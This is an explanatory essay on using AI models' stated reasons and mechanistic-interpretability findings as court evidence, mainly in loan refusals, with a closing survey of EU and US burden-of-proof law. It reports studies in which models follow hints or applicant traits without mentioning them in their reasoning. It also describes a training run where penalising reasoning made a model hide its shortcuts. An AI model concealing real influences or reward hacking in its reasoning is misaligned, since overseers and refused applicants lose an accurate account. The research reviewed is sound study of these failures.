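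Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought. They added a hint such as "the answer is C" and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Other researchers have warned that such tests can make the reasoning look less reliable than it is, because a text can leave out one cause and still be right about the others. In court, however, the omitted cause may be the one in dispute.

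*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning of twelve models with downloadable weights with the answers that users see. The models answered 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
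| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and included wrong answers that a model might have chosen without the hint. They still give an applicant good reason to request the logged reasoning as well as the refusal letter.

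A lending model would probably get much of its information from credit reports and bank statements that a software tool retrieves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how information reaches a model. They asked 15 models about contested subjects, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included signs of the user's own views in either the user's message or material from a tool. Some signs stated the views outright, while others left the model to infer them from emails, notes or browsing history.

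When a model's political answer followed the user's views, every model was less likely to record that decision in its reasoning if the information about those views came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model was also less likely to record it if it had to infer the views. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. Refusing a loan is a different task from tailoring a political answer, but a lender's model would typically also find a proxy for ethnicity in a retrieved document that doesn't state the ethnicity itself.

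### One added sentence in a loan application

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on synthetic applications. An automated system proposed facts that might sway a model, wrote paired versions of each application that differed in one such fact, and counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. It reported an unmentioned influence if the difference between the two counts was statistically significant and the model's reasoning cited the fact in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

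Two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other without citing religion in either decision. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs in which the decision changed. Five of the models favoured women, by up to 2.8 points, and Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English by 4.8 points.

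These are small average effects. The researchers ran each version only once, so any single reversed decision could be due to chance, and some rewritten applications may have changed more than the intended fact. An expert examining one applicant's refusal should therefore rely on repeated runs. If the lender's model refuses the application clearly less often when the postcode is different, and none of the written reasons mentions postcodes, the reasons omit something that mattered, even if everything they say about income is correct.

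Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that it mattered, either. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographics much more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Reruns would again be needed to check whether that is true. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports unfaithful reasoning in response to a variety of prompts without planted facts.

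An expert with a copy of the model can also edit its reasoning and let it continue from there. If the model still refuses after the expert changes "income is low" to "income is adequate", the original sentence may not have affected the decision. But the model may instead have used the income figure in the file, so this test is harder to interpret than changing the file.

The lender may not have the full reasoning to hand over. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the original. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary can add errors of its own. The applicant may need to subpoena the model's provider, which may not have kept the original.

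### When training changes what a model writes

A developer can accidentally make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without properly doing the task, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

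This small run did not produce any model Google released. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. A lender could easily repeat the mistake. If its compliance department penalises a model for writing about ethnicity or postcodes, the logs may mention them less often while the refusals stay the same. An applicant should therefore ask whether anyone trained or instructed the model to avoid certain subjects in its reasoning.

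In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models can control what their reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Both measures are imperfect guides to how useful the reasoning is for monitoring, but they make it risky to assume that one model's disclosure rate applies to its successor.

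### Asking the model afterwards

An explanation requested after the refusal may also describe a standard method instead of the one the model used. Barez and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one. Measurements inside the model showed that it had also used something like a lookup table for sums of about that size, but its explanation left this out.

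Such explanations still contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether they help an observer predict how a model will respond to altered inputs. For the best models, the explanations corrected only about a third of the observer's wrong predictions, but that could still help an expert decide which facts to vary first.

The wording of the request also affects how faithful an explanation is. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name changes that would reverse their own decisions. Larger models gave more faithful explanations, but one style of prompt produced explanations that were closer to human reasoning and less faithful. A lender's lawyers could arrive at such a prompt without meaning to deceive anyone, by rewording the question until the answer sounds sensible. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation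 Faithfulness* (2026) calls explanations detached from the decision "a fabricated paper trail". Its remedy is to reward models for mentioning the factors that influenced a decision and omitting those that didn't.

### How courts test people's reasons

People's accounts of their decisions have similar faults. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, almost all denied it. Turpin's models similarly tended to favor multiple-choice options because of their position, but gave other reasons for their answers.

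In American employment discrimination cases, an employer typically offers a lawful reason for its decision, and the worker tries to show that it is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury that disbelieves the employer can often infer discrimination from the falsehood, together with the worker's basic evidence. The inference makes sense because people who lie about their reasons usually have something to hide. It is much weaker for a language model, whose explanation may omit the influence of the order of the options as readily as the influence of somebody's race. If the model's stated reason is false, the real cause is still unknown and may be lawful.

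Many American courts also ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, even if the reason was mistaken. A loan officer who trusted the model's explanation could make that argument against an allegation of intentional discrimination. An honest belief would not excuse an inaccurate notice under Regulation B or the GDPR, because both require an account of what actually produced the decision.

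Records from the time can expose a pretext. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), Georgia prosecutors had given race-neutral reasons for removing every Black candidate from a jury. Their notes, which the defence obtained years later, marked the Black candidates' names in green and put them on a list of "definite NO's". The Supreme Court found that race had motivated at least two of the removals. Some of the stated reasons also applied to white candidates whom the prosecutors had accepted. Both tests have equivalents for a language model:

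| Test of a person's reasons | Equivalent for a language model | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Compare similar people whom the decision-maker treated differently | Rerun one file many times with one fact changed | Better than with a person |
| Read notes from the time | Read the logged reasoning, prompts and settings | Well for what they mention, poorly for what they omit |
| Look for reasons that change over time | Compare the log, the notice and later explanations | Partly, because the wording also varies by chance |
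| Question the decision-maker under oath | Question the model again | Poorly |
| Look for a motive | Question the people who trained and instructed the model | Well, if they kept records |

Cross-examination is far less useful with a language model because the model ordinarily has no memory of the refusal beyond what someone puts in the new prompt. It may also agree with a leading question, and it faces no penalty for perjury. The people who wrote its instructions can testify under oath, and they may know why the lender told it to discuss only income and credit history.

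American law already limits how public bodies can justify their decisions after the fact. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), an agency must generally defend a decision on the grounds it gave when it made the decision. If an agency asked a language model to justify a benefit cut after the claimant sued, it generally couldn't rely on that justification, however persuasive it was.

### Whose statement is it?

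American evidence law developed around people's statements and much simpler machines, so lawyers have to argue by analogy about model-written reasons. The applicant's easiest argument is that the reasons are the lender's own statement, which the hearsay rules let an opponent use. A lender that copies the model's reasons into a refusal letter has adopted them. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The applicant would find it harder to show that the lender had adopted a chain of thought that none of its employees read.

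The lender itself needs a hearsay exception, so it might argue that the log is a business record. That exception covers records that a business routinely makes at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge. An automatic log easily meets the timing requirement, but a model is not obviously "someone", and the applicant can cite the hint experiments as a reason to distrust the log. An explanation that the lender requests after a complaint is less likely to qualify. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about an accident as a routine record because its main use was in litigation.

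The lender's other option is to argue that the text is machine output and therefore not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court took this view of a map marker that Google Earth had placed automatically, because the hearsay rule applies only to people's statements. The court noted that a party must still show that the machine works reliably. The lender should have to show that the model's stated reasons match what changes its decisions, just as a party offering a map marker must show that the marker appears in the right place.

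Calling the text machine output could also, oddly, exempt it from a rule that would apply if a loan officer had written the same paragraph. Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that machine output needs safeguards of its own, including access to the machine before trial. Such safeguards seem particularly apt for a language model because the lender's instructions may have shaped the text. A judge could admit the log as proof of what the model wrote on the day of the refusal, and require reruns or other expert evidence before letting the lender argue that the log shows why the model refused.

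## Can an account of the model's internal mechanism serve as evidence?

An expert who doubts the reasons a language model writes can instead examine the computation behind its answer. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, look for circuits, which are sets of components inside a network that carry out a particular computation. They test a circuit by switching off a component or replacing its output to see what changes, which is called ablation. A circuit is appealing as evidence because it concerns what the model did and doesn't depend on what anyone wrote about it. But even for the loan formula, an expert could find that the component handling the postcode caused the refusal or that it had no effect, depending on how the network does the arithmetic.

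### Two networks with the same scores

A neural network calculates intermediate values, called activations, between its inputs and its output. The activations change from one applicant to the next, while the weights stay the same. A network can compute the loan score with only one intermediate value, in at least two ways. Both use max(0, …), which turns a negative result into zero.

- The first network computes *h* = max(0, B + C − 1) and a score of 20A + 10B + 30*h*.
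- The second network computes *k* = max(0, B − C) and a score of 20A + 40B − 30*k*.

The two networks give identical scores to all eight kinds of applicant. In the first, *h* is 1 only for people in the postcode group who have a short history, and it adds 30 points to their scores. The second adds 40 points for any short history, and *k* then subtracts 30 for people who live elsewhere.

| For the refused applicant | First network | Second network |
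|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value | *h* = 1 | *k* = 0 |
| Score | 60 | 60 |
| Score with that value switched off | 30 | 60 |
| Decision with that value switched off | Loan | Refused |

An expert who examined the first network could testify that a component penalising the postcode caused the refusal. In the second network, switching off *k* has no effect because *k* is already zero. A diagram of everything active in that network would show 20 points for low income and 40 for short history, but not the postcode. To see *k*'s effect, the expert would have to examine someone with the same income and history in another postcode, whose score would rise from 30 to 60 if *k* were switched off.

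In both networks, the applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode, so the postcode is a but-for cause of the refusal. Even so, a lender might well prefer the second diagram, and could say that the network merely gives a discount to people who live elsewhere.

An expert can read the weights to find out which network the lender used, and a matching hash can confirm that the file is the right one. Larger networks pose a further problem, because experts can agree on every weight and still give different accounts of how the network works.

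### The circuit for a missing name

The best-known early circuit concerns a much simpler task than lending. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to …", where the right answer is Mary. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56.

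They concentrated on attention heads, the components that move information between words. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. To find the ones that mattered, the researchers used activation patching, which means running the model on one input while replacing a component's activation with the value it had on another input. Their other input was a similar sentence with three different names, so that no name was repeated. If patching a head shrank the gap, that head had carried information the model used to pick the right name. They started with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards, eventually finding a circuit of 26 heads. It works roughly like this:

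1. Some heads detect that John appears twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from John.
3. A final group copies the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

When the researchers replaced the heads outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit still produced 87% of the gap. They did not replace the network's other main components, the MLP layers, which process information at each word, so the circuit's 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

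Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, whereas the rate was 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John again. A jury could easily understand this test, and an opponent with a copy of the model could repeat it. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

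They also found that switching off all the heads that normally copy the name reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over. An ablation that changes nothing therefore doesn't show that the component was unused. A lender's expert could switch off a component that carries information about ethnicity, see the same refusal, and wrongly tell a jury that ethnicity played no part. Income and postcode hide each other's effects in the same way when the loan cut-off is 30.

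Wang and colleagues added these backup heads to the circuit and checked for further omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the remaining gaps. The gaps stayed close for random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. An opposing expert would run the same kind of search. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had also matched the full model well on the basic test, so a high score on that test is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

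### Features and attribution graphs

Attention heads are large components that do many unrelated jobs, and single neurons are often no easier to interpret. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the first network's activations as a short list of "features". In a simple version, training makes this total as small as possible:

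‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

- *a* is the list of activations at one point in the model.
- *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, which are never negative.
- *â* is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild *a* from those features.
- λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of many features at once.

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second pushes most features to zero for any given text. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas". The label is their interpretation, and the formula does not guarantee that it is right.

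In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used a related method to trace individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the features behind one answer and their effects on each other:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP layers that is built from features. The version for Haiku had up to 30 million.
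2. Run it on one prompt, copying the original model's attention and adding a correction wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. Delete the least influential features. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones together.
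6. Suppress or boost those groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is strong evidence that the Texas features affected the original answer. The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the route through Texas was only part of the explanation.

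The method often fails. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model without corrections on prompts that the original, a model smaller than Haiku, had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next word matched the original's for 50% of these prompts. On Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successful examples capture only a small part of the mechanism. A refused applicant needs an explanation of one particular decision, so they can't move on to another case when the method fails, as a researcher can.

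The graphs take the model's attention as given, so they can show that information moved from one part of a text to another but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice answer about the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how the model had picked out 1945. This gap would matter particularly in a lending case, where a graph may not show how the model chose between "approve" and "refuse" after reading a long application.

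The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even if the answer depended on their being inactive. The second loan network's decision depends on *k* being zero, which happens because the applicant lives in the postcode group. A graph of active components would omit *k*. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two prompts that differ in the relevant respect. For the loan model, that means also tracing an applicant with a different postcode.

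### Different descriptions of the same network

Both sides could have the right weights and enough computing power to test every possible circuit, and still disagree. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list the candidate explanations and check them one by one.

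"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tried both of the usual ways to explain a network's mechanism. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. This produced many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each one. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The standard test for a match changes an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, and checks that both then give the same output. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

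Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network must have one true breakdown into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of molecules, cells or organs, depending on what they want to explain, and none of these descriptions refutes the others. This is a fair reply to someone who expects a single correct breakdown, but it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail and still found incompatible ones.

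A court can often avoid choosing between competing descriptions of a model's mechanism. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to make correct predictions or allow people to control the model. A judge can ask whether the descriptions disagree about anything that matters to the claim. If both experts accept that a different postcode would have secured the loan, it doesn't matter whether they call the mechanism a penalty or a discount. If they disagree about the postcode's effect, someone should run the model with a different postcode. The lack of a unique description is a much more serious problem for an expert who claims to have found the only reason for the refusal.

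### How the expert's choices affect the result

An expert who switches off a component also has to decide what to put in its place. Zero is the simplest choice, but the component's average activation or its value from another input may be more realistic. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including whether to alter whole components or only the connections between them. They compared seven earlier works and found that no two had made the same choices. Small changes in the procedure often greatly changed how faithful a circuit appeared. Wang and colleagues, for example, had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing whole components.

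In the loan networks, for example, *h* and *k* both average 0.25 if the eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Value used in place of *h* or *k* | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30, loan | 60, refused |
| Average over all eight kinds of applicant | 37.5, loan | 52.5, refused |
| Value for the same applicant with a different postcode | 30, loan | 30, loan |

The last method gives the same answer for both networks because it tests what would have happened with a different postcode, which is the legally relevant question. In these networks it is also equivalent to changing the postcode in the file, since the postcode affects the score only through *h* or *k*. An expert who reports an ablation should explain what comparison the replacement value represents, and there may be no good explanation when that value is zero.

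An expert who uses a sparse autoencoder also chooses a random seed, perhaps without noticing, and a different seed can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Llama itself had not changed, so the variation came entirely from the autoencoders.

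More recent work makes this instability less worrying. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output, while unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. The unstable features also reflected structure that recurred across training runs, although each autoencoder divided it up differently. An expert could therefore train several autoencoders and rely mainly on features that keep reappearing, because an "ethnicity feature" from a single training run would be easy to challenge.

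Researchers can also find convincing patterns where a network has learned nothing. They often judge a feature's label by whether it predicts which new texts will activate the feature. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heap and others showing that labels can score highly on this test even when the structure they describe is random. Brain researchers had a similar problem. In 2009 a team scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity because they had deliberately tested thousands of points without correcting for chance.

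The remedy is to run the same analysis on a control. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, did this for models that work through problems in hidden steps, which are lists of numbers instead of words. Earlier researchers had found patterns in those numbers that looked like a search through possible answers. Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in models without the mechanism that supposedly produced them, and some in untrained models. Removing the hidden steps from one of the original models reduced accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8% on a task about following links, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. An expert who looked only at the patterns would not have known which task depended on the hidden steps.

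### What could an expert show about ethnicity?

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to match each causal claim to the experiment behind it. They distinguish claims about correlation, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers, roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. In court, however, a witness who finds one of several circuits and calls it "the circuit" should expect to be challenged for implying that it is the only one.

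Suppose the lender uses a language model to read applications, and the applicant suspects that the model infers ethnicity from details such as names, shops on bank statements and university. An expert with access to the model's weights could investigate in three stages, each supporting a different claim.

The first claim is that the model's activations contain information about ethnicity. To test this, the expert trains a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict people's ethnicity from the activations, and tests it on people who were not in its training data. If the probe does well, the information is there, but the model may never use it. A probe might also do equally well on an untrained network, so the expert should run the same test on one.

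Next, the expert edits the activations to remove or change that information and counts the refusals. Suppose the model normally refuses 400 of 1,000 applications and refuses 330 after the edit, while equally large edits in random directions never change the total by more than 15. That difference would be good evidence that the edited information affects refusals for applications like these. The expert must also check that the edit did not change information about income, because the two may overlap inside the model. Joshi and colleagues warn that a direction which reliably changes a model's behaviour may mix several concepts.

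To explain the applicant's own refusal, the expert needs to run the same experiment on that applicant's file. If the model refuses the application in 60 of 100 normal runs and in 30 of 100 runs after the edit, the edited information probably made a difference. Joshi and colleagues regard claims of this kind as hard to verify, because someone has to specify what stays fixed when one thing changes. With a stored model, the expert can at least run the edited computation and see the result, though it remains uncertain whether the edit changed only ethnicity.

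Even a successful experiment would not show that anyone meant to discriminate. A plaintiff does not have to prove motive when a policy is openly discriminatory, but the lender would argue that a pattern learned from data is not such a policy.

### The expert's report under *Daubert*

If the applicant's expert put these results in a report, the lender would probably ask a US federal judge to exclude it. The *Daubert* factors would not all favour the same side.

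The report is strongest on testing, since another expert can repeat every edit and compare the refusals. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular models with downloadable weights. If the lender adapted one of those models, both sides could start from the same public tool. If it rents a model from a provider that keeps the weights, neither side can produce the graphs or repeat the edits without the provider's cooperation or a court order.

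Only some of this research has been peer reviewed. A leading machine-learning conference published the GPT-2 research as *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), but Anthropic's researchers published their 2025 papers on their own site. The lender can also argue that a study of one model proves little about another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised a measure of whether two networks solve a task in the same way, where 1 means the measure cannot tell them apart. They first checked that it could distinguish hand-built networks that sort a list of numbers from others that count them. On the missing-name task, GPT-2 and another family of models, Pythia, scored an average of 0.13 when compared with each other, while comparisons within the two families scored 0.73 and 0.92. The circuit in GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence of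 how Pythia does the same task, and even weaker evidence of how a lender's model assesses loans.

The report is weakest on error rate, because none of the published figures measures how often an expert wrongly concludes that a trait affected a decision. The 87% for the GPT-2 circuit measures how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces, and Anthropic's "quarter of the prompts" measures how often researchers learned something satisfying. Ameisen and colleagues also report that graphs predicted one feature's influence on another fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 with measured effects, but did much worse many layers later. They made many mistakes in labelling features even for two-digit addition, where they could check every possible sum.

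An expert could estimate an error rate for the case at hand by making several copies of the lender's model and training half of them to penalise a harmless trait, such as owning a dog. A colleague who didn't know which copies had the rule would then apply the expert's method to all of them. The court would learn more from the number of wrong answers than from any published average error rate. However, the test would be expensive, and a planted rule may be easier to find than one the model learned from ordinary data.

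The lender can cite the seven works that Miller and colleagues compare, which used seven different procedures, to argue that the method lacks settled standards. The expert can partly answer this by filing the choice of ablation, the number of seeds and the controls with the court before running any tests, and by also reporting results with the usual alternatives.

General acceptance depends on how much the expert claims. Researchers widely use ablation and patching to test whether a component affects an output, but they have not agreed on what the basic parts of a network are or when an account of them is complete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has more than two dozen authors, including several from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Lindsey and colleagues themselves call the field "pre-paradigmatic". In a state that still follows *Frye*,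 where general acceptance decides admissibility, testimony that a certain edit changed the refusals would have a much better chance of being admitted than testimony that the expert had found the model's reason.

A judge could reasonably admit the results of the edits if the expert used controls and fixed the procedure in advance. The judge would also have good reason to exclude any opinion that the circuit is the only or complete explanation. An attribution graph that nobody has tested on the original model should not be admissible as proof of how that model reached its decision.

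### When is it worth looking inside?

If the suspected factor is a single field in the application, an expert should change that field and run the model again, which takes less work than an internal edit and gives the other side less to dispute. An internal edit becomes useful when hints about ethnicity are scattered through a long application. Changing the name alone would leave the other hints in place, and rewriting the whole file could change details that a lender may properly consider. Editing the model's internal representation of ethnicity could, in principle, test all the hints together.

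Like a SHAP chart, an attribution graph can help the expert decide what to test. If a graph for the refused applicant includes a feature that responds to the name of a particular university, the expert can replace that name in the application, run the model repeatedly and testify only about the results of those runs.

These methods are much less useful to a lender that wants to prove its model ignored ethnicity. If a search finds no ethnicity feature, the autoencoder may simply have missed it, and switching off a feature may have no effect because other components take over. The lender would do better to report how often it refuses similar applicants of different ethnicities, together with reruns in which many hints of ethnicity change at once. If it offers a negative result from inside the model, it should first show that the same search finds a penalty deliberately planted in a copy of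 the model.

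## What should follow when no adequate explanation can be given?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses an applicant. A year later the lender switches to a newer model and keeps neither the old weights nor the logs. When the applicant sues, the only remaining evidence is a letter citing low income and a short credit history. No expert can check whether those factors led to the refusal, so the applicant, who has to prove the claim, will probably lose.

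It seems unfair for the person challenging a decision to lose because the lender can't explain it, since the lender chose both the model and the records it kept. But an unexplained decision may still have been lawful, so it would also be unfair if the lender always lost. Courts could instead presume certain facts against the lender. Lawmakers could ban opaque models from some decisions, require models that people can read, or rely on test results in place of explanations.

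### Presuming what the claimant can't prove

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. Suppose an insulin pump uses a learned model to set doses, and an overdose injures a patient. The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

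1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It does the same if the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
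3. If the pump was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If the patient still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity in the recitals, which explain the law's purpose. A patient does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its characteristics make the case hard to prove. According to the recitals, national courts often demand a high degree of probability, so it helps a claimant a lot to have to show only that something is likely. The gain may be small in Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than not".

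The case for this approach is that manufacturers know more than patients and decide what records to keep. The main objection is that a manufacturer that disclosed everything could still lose because nobody understands its model. But it can rebut any of the presumptions without explaining how the model works internally. It could run the stored model on the patient's readings and show that the dose was medically right. The German chambers of commerce also expect people to become more willing to sue (DIHK, *Product liability extended*).

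The Directive applies to products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, although a substantial update can count as a new product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone developed or supplied it commercially. The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. The recitals exclude financial loss or discrimination alone, so a refused loan applicant cannot use these presumptions.

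Many member states will miss the deadline for putting the Directive into national law. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an injured Austrian may have to ask a court to interpret the old law in light of the Directive. National versions will also differ. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which the Directive may not allow.

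A separate directive on AI liability might have helped the loan applicant more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, potentially including those for discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over reviving it. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while the centre-right regards the AI Act as sufficient. However, the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and does not itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

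Older European equality law may partly help a claimant who cannot get an adequate explanation. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid women less on average than men under a system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), it added that a company's refusal to give a rejected job applicant any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. EU law on racial discrimination has a similar rule on the burden of proof and covers services such as loans. A loan applicant with statistics showing that a lender refuses people from an ethnic minority more often could therefore argue that the lender must justify its opaque model. The argument is much weaker without such statistics.

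### American inferences

American courts have older tools for cases where an explanation is missing. One is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the accident alone. In the English case that established the doctrine, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The claimant traditionally has to show that such accidents don't normally happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and that the claimant was not to blame. In most states the jury may draw the inference but does not have to.

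The doctrine suits a robot that drops a barrel better than a model that refuses a loan. Careful lenders refuse loans every day, so a refusal is no sign of negligence. Even with the insulin pump, a jury may have no experience of how often models made by careful manufacturers fail.

The other tool is the adverse inference, by which a court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. For lost electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The rule also applies only if the party should have been preserving the records for litigation. The result differs from the Directive in some important cases:

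| Situation | EU Directive | US federal court |
|---|---|---|
| The company disobeys an order to disclose. | The court presumes a defect. | The judge may treat the disputed fact as proved. |
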